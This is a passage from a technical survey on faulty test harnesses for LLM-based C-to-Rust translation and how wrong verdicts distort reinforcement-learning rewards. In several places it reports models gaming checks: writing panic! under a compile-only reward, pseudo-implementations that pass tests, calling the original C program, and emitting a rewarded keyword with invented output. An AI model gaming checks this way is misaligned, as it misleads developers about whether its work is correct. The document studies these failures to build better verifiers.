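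The fuzzer's released command had a similar problem, because it only replays saved inputs and only two of VERT's 506 benchmark programs come with any. VERT's records don't show whether the original passes came from this command or from real fuzzing. When Hassnain fuzzed the 36 faulty integer functions properly, for 30 seconds each, the fuzzer reported failures in 24, but only six of these were real differences on inputs where the C is well defined.

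A positive control can't detect a vacuous check, because a correct program passes a vacuous check as well as a working one. The harness also has to run a program known to be wrong.

### Comparing only part of the output

In three cases, the check ran an input that exposes the error and accepted the translation anyway, because it looked at only part of the result.

SACTOR checks Rust translations using each C project's own tests. One project calculates poker odds, and its translation contained an unfinished function that returned true for every card. The project's test printed a failure message but ended with exit code 0, which by convention means success. SACTOR checks only the exit code, so it accepted the translation.

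C2SaferRust's translation of `head`, which prints the start of a file, loses the last part of its output in some cases. One of the acceptance tests uses a file from which it loses 4,095 bytes. However, the test checks whether `head` reports a full disk, so it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that behaves like one. This is a good way to test error messages, but the output isn't saved, so the test can't detect the missing bytes.

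RustMap translated the compression program bzip2 into Rust. The Rust version puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every compressed file, so the ordinary bzip2 program refuses to open them. RustMap's check first ran the file through `bzip2recover`, a tool for rescuing damaged files, and then decompressed the result. This is over-normalization, because the repair step removed the difference that a user would care about.

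All three faults are in the comparator, and running more inputs would not have fixed them. Every test file for the bzip2 translation exposed the extra bytes, and the check still passed.

### Recorded outputs that the C doesn't produce

AdaTrans translates short programs of the kind used in job interviews. Its repair loop compares the Rust program's outputs with the expected outputs that came with each problem, without running the C program. A fuzzing check comes later. For seven of the 100 problems that Hassnain tested, the C program doesn't produce the expected outputs.

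The repair loop was therefore using the wrong reference. A faithful translation would fail the recorded examples, and the model would then change it until it matched them instead of the C. Three of AdaTrans's nine faulty translations follow the recorded outputs in this way. AdaTrans didn't count any of the three as solved, so they don't inflate its final success rate, but the loop had still steered the model away from faithful translation. A reward based on the same examples would favour unfaithful translations over faithful ones.

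The recorded output may well be the right answer to the original problem, in which case the bug is in the C program. A benchmark for solving the problem should keep that output, but a benchmark for translation should replace it with whatever the C program returns, or drop the problem. Running every test vector on the C program, as TRACTOR does, would have exposed the mismatch in seconds.

### Sound comparisons on the wrong inputs

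ACTOR is the clearest example of a sound comparison run on too few inputs. It translates TRACTOR's programs and counts a translation as correct if it passes the hidden test vectors. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of the recorded inputs and found defects only in translations that ACTOR had rejected. But new inputs exposed faults in 26 translations that ACTOR had accepted.

- Fourteen differ from the C only in how they read numbers. C's input functions skip the space in " 12" and read 3 from "3.14" when they expect a whole number, while Rust's usual function rejects both.
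- Nine crash on text in an unexpected encoding or when part of the input is missing.
- Three differ on very long lines, on how they spell NaN, or on shifting a negative number.

These inputs are ordinary, but people tend not to write them when testing whether a program works.

Random inputs can miss errors in the same way. According to the paper on Syzygy, its translation of a compressor passed tests on a million random inputs, each between 10 and 10 million characters long. That range excludes the empty input, on which the translation is wrong because the C still writes a final block and the Rust writes nothing.

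`buffer_append_n` should add the first n characters of a string to a buffer, but the Rust translation in His2Trans ignores n and adds the whole string. The translation fails the C project's test for this function, but His2Trans had replaced the project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which calls the function.

FLOURINE shows that a good check isn't enough if nobody keeps track of its results. Its fuzzer correctly rejected all six of its faulty translations. In one of them, the C packs four bytes into a single number, while the Rust adds them up. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337. But for 20 programs, the published collection of successful translations contains the model's rejected first attempt instead of the version that passed.

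A harness can also be too strict. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes tests of programs translated from COBOL, an old business language, with 500 generated inputs per program. No translation passed all 500, so a reward that required this would be zero for every translation. The paper takes the failures as evidence that the tests are thorough, and the tests do execute 88% of the statements in the original programs. But a fifth of the inputs are cut to random lengths and contain unprintable characters, and the COBOL programs may never have been meant to handle such data.

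### Planting bugs to measure a check

One way to find out how much a check misses is to give it programs with known bugs. Software testers call this mutation analysis.

1. Start with a translation that agrees with the C.
2. Make one small change, such as replacing < with <= or adding 1 to a constant.
3. Run the check on the changed program and record whether it notices.
4. Undo the change, make a different one, and repeat.

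The share of planted bugs that a check catches is a rough measure of its power. VERT's Kani check would have caught none that produced a wrong result, which would have revealed that its assertion was unreachable. The poker program's test would also have caught none of these, because the exit code was always 0.

Only one of the 34 systems in Hassnain's survey, *Heimdall* (2026), had tested its own check on translations known to be wrong. It translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel and compares the compiled versions mathematically. Hassnain couldn't include it in the re-test because its programs don't run outside the kernel.

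Hassnain did plant bugs to measure the harnesses used in the re-test. The results vary enormously.

| System whose translations contained the planted bugs | Bugs planted | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 64 | 91% |
| FLOURINE | 632 | 88% |
| AdaTrans | 410 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 109 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 113 | 53% |
| ACTOR | 393 | At least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | 1,892 | 20% |

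For VERT, the harness caught at least 78% of the planted bugs in integer functions and at least 60% in functions with arrays or decimals. These percentages describe Hassnain's harnesses, not the systems' own checks, but they mean that 160 is a minimum, because a harness that misses four in five planted bugs has probably missed real ones too.

The 20% makes the harness look worse than it is, because some changes make no difference to what a program does. In a function that returns the larger of two numbers, replacing `a > b` with `a >= b` changes which branch runs only when the numbers are equal, and then both branches return the same value. No test could catch that change, so it shouldn't count against the harness. For C2SaferRust, Hassnain found 935 missed bugs that might matter. Of these, 619 were in code that the inputs never executed, so a developer at least knows where to look.

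Planted bugs are also simpler than most of the mistakes that models make. If the inputs contain only clean numbers such as "12", a harness could catch every changed operator in a program and still miss that the translation reads numbers differently from C. It would make sense to add real mistakes from earlier translations to the planted bugs.

Feng and colleagues use a much cruder version to decide which functions they can evaluate. They delete the whole body of a Rust function and run the project's tests. If a test fails, they treat the function as covered. The failure shows that the test depends on the function, but the same test may still pass when the function is only slightly wrong.

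### From released translations to rewards

Hassnain examined translations that developers had published, not models trained on these checks, so the re-test doesn't show that any model learned to exploit the checks. The repair loops are fairly similar to such training, though. A loop that revises a translation until it passes will remove the mistakes its check can detect and leave the others. Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure over thousands of tasks, and it changes the model as well as the translation.

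A vacuous check would be the worst one to use as a reward. If every program that compiles also passes, the model is in effect rewarded only for compiling, and Feng and colleagues' model responded to that kind of reward by writing `panic!`. Kani would catch a panic, but a function that always returns 0 would still pass.

Models may also pass in ways that no input can expose. Yao, Guan and colleagues warn in *SpeC2Rust* (2026) that generated Rust can pass a project's tests yet be a "pseudo implementation" that lacks the original program's logic. They make the test scripts read-only so that the model can't edit them during repair. *CodeMeepo* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which developers finalize the acceptance tests before work begins and the agent writing the code never sees the tests' source. Candidate programs have also passed by having the original program do the work, a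 shortcut that the benchmark ProgramBench forbids, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues explain in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).

Five stored inputs per function, as in Luo and colleagues' reward, are too few. If a mistake shows up on 10% of inputs, five random ones all miss it with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

while fifty miss it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Since the C program is available throughout training, the harness could even draw new inputs for every batch of rollouts. It would have to filter each new input for undefined behaviour, though, and random inputs alone would still miss cases like the empty file. A few fixed values at the edges of the domain are worth more there than thousands of random ones.

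Before training starts, a developer should run a known-correct translation and a set of deliberately broken ones through the same code that will compute the reward. The correct one should get the full reward, and as many of the broken ones as possible should get less. A function that only panics, one that always returns 0, and one that calls the original C are also worth including.

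## What wrong verdicts do to training

During reinforcement learning, a verdict matters only in comparison with the other verdicts on the same task. A common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) makes this comparison by calculating an advantage for each rollout in the task's group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so making one program more likely always makes others in the group less likely.

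### A group of eight with a wrong reference

Suppose the reference has a bug that affects one of the test inputs. The model writes eight programs: five are correct, two have unrelated bugs, and one has the same bug as the reference. If a program must pass every test to earn 1, the five correct ones get 0 and only the one with the shared bug gets 1. The group mean is 1/8 = 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The program with the shared bug has an advantage of

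(1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65,

and each of the other seven has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38. GRPO discourages the correct programs exactly as much as the two with unrelated bugs.

With a correct reference, each correct program would have had an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Programs with the shared bug instead get more than three times the advantage that a correct program would have had, because a passing program's advantage grows as fewer programs in the group pass, up to +3.87 for a lone pass in a group of 16.

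If none of the eight programs repeats the bug, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The harm therefore depends on how often the model makes the reference's mistake. If 1% of its programs have the bug, about 8% of groups contain at least one of them, and if 5% do, about 34% of groups do. Training on a group in which only some programs have the bug makes it more common in later groups. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong answer "active" if the model's rollouts can produce it and "inactive" if they can't. A reference's wrong answers are probably inactive if it prints nonsense and active if it misses an edge case that many programmers also miss.

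Some harnesses instead set the reward to the fraction of tests passed. Suppose there are ten tests, the reference is wrong on one, and the two programs with unrelated bugs pass four each. The correct programs earn 0.9, the program with the same bug as the reference earns 1, and the other two earn 0.4.

| Program | Right reference, all tests must pass | Wrong reference, all tests must pass | Wrong reference, share of tests passed |
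|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five correct ones | +0.77 | −0.38 | +0.50 |
| Each of the two with unrelated bugs | −1.29 | −0.38 | −1.71 |
| The one with the shared bug | −1.29 | +2.65 | +0.94 |

Partial credit helps, because GRPO now encourages the correct programs too. It also lets the model learn from groups in which no program repeats the bug. But this benefit fades as the model improves. When a group contains seven correct programs and one with the shared bug, the correct programs get a reward of 0.9 and the buggy one gets 1. The advantages are then −0.38 and +2.65 again, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1.

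### Redrawn errors and persistent errors

In many experiments on wrong rewards, researchers flip some verdicts at random, choosing again each time the model attempts a task. A bug in a reference program, by contrast, produces the same wrong verdict on the same program every time.

Redrawn errors partly cancel out. Suppose the harness flips a whole group, so that each reward r becomes 1 − r. The group mean m becomes 1 − m, and each difference from the mean becomes

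(1 − r) − (1 − m) = −(r − m).

The standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage A turns into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, use this result to explain why models can learn from noisy rewards. With p = 0.2, a correct program that should get an advantage of +0.77 gets +0.46 on average. Learning is slower but still goes in the right direction as long as p is below 0.5. The calculation is exact only for the average advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model, so the updates may not shrink by the same factor.

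This result does not apply to a wrong reference, because its errors do not cancel out. In the group of eight, the correct programs get −0.38 instead of +0.77, and they get a negative advantage again whenever the model meets the task and one of its programs repeats the bug. No later draw gives them the +0.77. The wrong reference rewards only programs that repeat its bug, whereas flipping every verdict in the group would also reward the two programs with unrelated bugs.

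Persistent errors on different tasks can still partly cancel out. If 5% of references are wrong in unrelated ways, the other 95% still reward reading the task carefully, and the model may at worst memorise a few odd answers. If the overall error rate is the same but the wrong references share a mistake, such as mishandling empty lists, their effects add up, and the model may repeat the mistake on new tasks.

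### Experiments with redrawn errors

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 tasks from MBPP, sampling 16 programs per task. The reward was the share of three tests that a program passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no proper block of code. They flipped the test results of whole groups at random during training, then scored the trained models on 90 other tasks without flips.

The score, averaged over two fixed points late in training, stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's 89.0% at every noise rate from 5% to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The 95% intervals are wide, though, running from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 at 20% noise. The table uses the best score from each run, which shows how much noise training tolerates.

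| Groups flipped | Expected signal left (1 − 2p) | Change in best score, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 60% | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 40% | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 20% | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0% | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

Even with the test verdicts flipped in half the groups, the best score was 59.9%, up from 48.7% before training. The verdicts then carried no information, but the penalty for a missing code block was never flipped, so the model could still learn to format its answers.

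Flipping whole groups is also a mild kind of noise. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual rollouts, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups. They had only two runs with individual flips, but the advantage formula may explain the gap. If all 16 programs in a group fail, flipping every verdict changes nothing because the rewards stay equal, while flipping just one gives a wrong program an advantage of almost 4.

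They also tried replacing the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. A judge like this probably makes the same mistake whenever it sees similar code, so its errors are closer to those of a wrong reference. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each result comes from one run.

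Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reduce the quality of a harness to one number:

J = share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted.

Their mathematical model of GRPO predicts that wrong programs eventually disappear whenever J is above 0, and that noise affects only how long this takes. If J is below 0, wrong programs eventually replace the correct ones. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped verdicts at random, each independently of the others. The language model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

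| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning is harder to judge, because training stopped after two passes through the data, too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

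The two harnesses with J = 0.3 differ because false acceptances make correct programs stand out less. In the mathematical model, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong programs is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model being trained solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 for the harness that only rejects too much and 0.44 for the one that only accepts too much. The gap is therefore more than twice as large with the first harness, at least early in training.

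For the group of eight with the wrong reference, the harness accepts none of the five correct programs and one of the three wrong ones, so J = 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Because J is negative, the analysis by Rad and colleagues also predicts that training on this task will make the model more likely to write wrong programs. But if 5% of tasks were like this and the rest had perfect references, J over the whole set would still look excellent, at about 0.93.

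### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong verdicts that depend on what the model writes. It used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a computer can always check. With correct verdicts, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

In one experiment the harness accepted any answer within a set fraction of the right one, as a loose tolerance would. Accuracy rose, then leveled off below what training achieved without these false acceptances. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the rewards in a group no longer differed. When the harness accepted errors on only one side of the right answer, there were fewer false acceptances at first, but the final models were worse, perhaps because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

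A model that writes GPU kernels could fare worse. If every wrong kernel passed the comparison, a reward based on speed would still favour the fastest one.

Egashira and colleagues also had the harness accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Neither word was harmful in itself, but "python" usually came with bad arithmetic.

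False rejections did much less harm in these experiments. When the harness rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and then learned normally. When it rejected all answers in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese. A model trained against a reference that breaks ties in an odd way could similarly learn that rule. If the stored output is wrong, however, no correct program can pass, so the model has no other correct answer to switch to.

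That may explain why *AceReason-Nemotron* reports a worse result for false rejections. The developers added contest problems whose official solution failed the tests, or whose tests they couldn't verify. The model stopped improving at a lower level than it did without these problems. They suspect it abandoned correct algorithms because the faulty tests rejected them, and then didn't use them on new problems. In a separate run they added problems with weak tests, and accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training. Both results are plausible, but the paper shows only the training curves and doesn't give the number of added problems, so we can't tell from it how many wrong tests a training set can tolerate before training suffers.

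### Wrong gold queries in text-to-SQL

The clearest evidence about wrong references comes from text-to-SQL, where the reference query is called the gold query. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) reviewed 600 random training questions from BIRD. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They corrected 372 of the 600, or 62%.

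They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original questions and once on the corrected ones, and tested them on a part of BIRD that others had already corrected. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original set. This tests the effect of wrong references much better than random flips do, because the errors are real mistakes by human annotators and both sets contain the same 600 items.

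The 62% figure overstates how many rewards were wrong, because a wrong gold query can still return the right table by chance. The true rate of wrong verdicts is unknown, but it is presumably far higher than most developers would consider safe for training.

A known correction for noisy rewards didn't help. It adjusts the rewards using the estimated error rates and assumes that errors occur at random. Models trained with it on the original questions remained 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on the corrected set.

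Zhu and Kang also experimented with mathematics problems. Earlier researchers had reported that a model improved greatly even when all the answers it trained on were wrong. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those answers were right and had been falsely rejected, because the problem had several valid answers or the comparator failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed the right answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 9.0% lower on the benchmark MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and about the same as when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

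The wrong answers came from the same model, so they were active in the sense described earlier. The model earned 149% more reward from them than from the right answers, since it only had to repeat its own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answers, the model did worse after training than before. Random answers can still be active, because a lucky guess occasionally matches one. When that guess is the only match in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of +3.87, so the model may have learned to guess.

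Smaller amounts of noise cost less. With 10% wrong answers the loss was about 1.5%, and it grew steadily as the share increased.

### Software tasks before and after an audit

The problem also occurs in training sets for coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes an audit of SWE-Gym in which two language models looked for tests that reject correct fixes. The models wrote an alternative fix that followed the problem description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected a reasonable alternative. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% met this criterion. Two researchers checked 45 suspicious test conditions by hand and both agreed with the models on 33, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

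One task that closely resembles the group of eight has tests that require a second feature the description never mentions. Of 40 rollouts, 30 did what the description asked and received no reward. The only rollout that received one had gone beyond the description. As the only pass in its group of eight, it would have an advantage of +2.65 under the formula above.

In another task, the description asks for a warning but doesn't give its wording, and the tests require the exact sentence the project's developers wrote. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence, presumably by luck or from memory, and passed. Four of the others failed only because of the wording.

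The researchers then traced which flawed tasks affected training. They used 512 of the original tasks and sampled eight rollouts for each one from a 9-billion-parameter model.

| Tasks in the original set | Share with tests that reject correct fixes | What the flawed ones contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved in eight attempts before training | 74% | 0.9% of the groups whose rewards differed |
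| Sometimes solved | 20% | 19.5% of the groups whose rewards differed |

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, partly to save computing time. This would remove 40% of the flawed tasks in this set, but those are mostly harmless because all their rollouts score 0. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves would all remain.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained the same model on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set.

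| Training tasks | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

After training on the audited set, the model scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than after training on the original set, although the sets shared 314 tasks and were equally difficult. Individual runs vary by a few points, but every audited run improved more than every original run when averaged over both benchmarks. Better rewards may explain the difference, but the model may also have benefited because the hard tasks in the audited set could be solved, which gave it more to learn from.

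The extra tests in the last row targeted false acceptances. About a quarter of the passing patches on audited tasks were wrong, and the new tests caught a quarter of those. Training with the new tests made no detectable difference, but the benchmarks may be unable to show one because the same sort of wrong patch passes their own tests.

### Where the results conflict

| Study | Wrong verdicts or answers | Redrawn or persistent | Loss compared with clean training |
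|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups flipped | Redrawn | Under 1 point, with wide intervals |
| Rad and colleagues | 10% of correct and 20% of wrong programs | Redrawn | 2.2 points |
| Zhu and Kang, SQL | 62% of items needed correction | Persistent | 5.7% to 12.1% |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 10% of answers | Persistent | About 1.5% |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 28% of tasks flawed | Persistent | 2.4 and 2.7 points |

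Plesner and colleagues and Zhu and Kang study different kinds of error, so their results conflict less than they seem to, especially from the titles alone. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' study are random and affect at most half the groups. In Zhu and Kang's study, the errors are tied to particular questions and affect most of them. Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang object to random flips for the same reason, since most harnesses return the same verdict each time.

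Studies disagree about how much harm persistent errors do at moderate rates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced right answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which should be about the worst kind of persistent error. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models still scored close to the clean result. Zhu and Kang used similar errors and concluded that no level of noise is safe. The disagreement is partly about wording, because a loss of 1.5% can be called either "close" or "measurable". The rest may be due to the models, which differed a lot in how readily they learned the wrong answers.

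The studies also differ on which error is worse. Egashira and colleagues found that false acceptances can ruin training while false rejections mostly delay it, and Rad and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. On SWE-Gym, removing false rejections helped, and removing some false acceptances with extra tests didn't. But a rejected fix on SWE-Gym often means that the tests reward an arbitrary detail, which does more harm than a delay, and the extra tests left three quarters of the false acceptances in place.

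Most developers will probably lose only a few points to wrong verdicts. Validated inputs in CodeContests+ and the checkers of Zheng and colleagues also produced gains of about one to three points. Wrong verdicts are more worrying when many references are wrong or share a mistake that the model already tends to make.

Developers can't find these cases from the training reward. Of the three sets with a reported training reward, the SWE-Gym set that excluded never-solved tasks had the highest, yet models trained on it did no better on average than those trained on the original tasks. Developers can instead look for groups in which one or two rollouts pass and the rest fail in the same way, then compare a passing program with a failing one. If the difference is something the task doesn't require, the reference or the comparator needs fixing.

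Occasional correct verdicts can also help, even if using them at every step is impractical. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect harness on one step in ten, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered. The run that had collapsed needed it on every second step.
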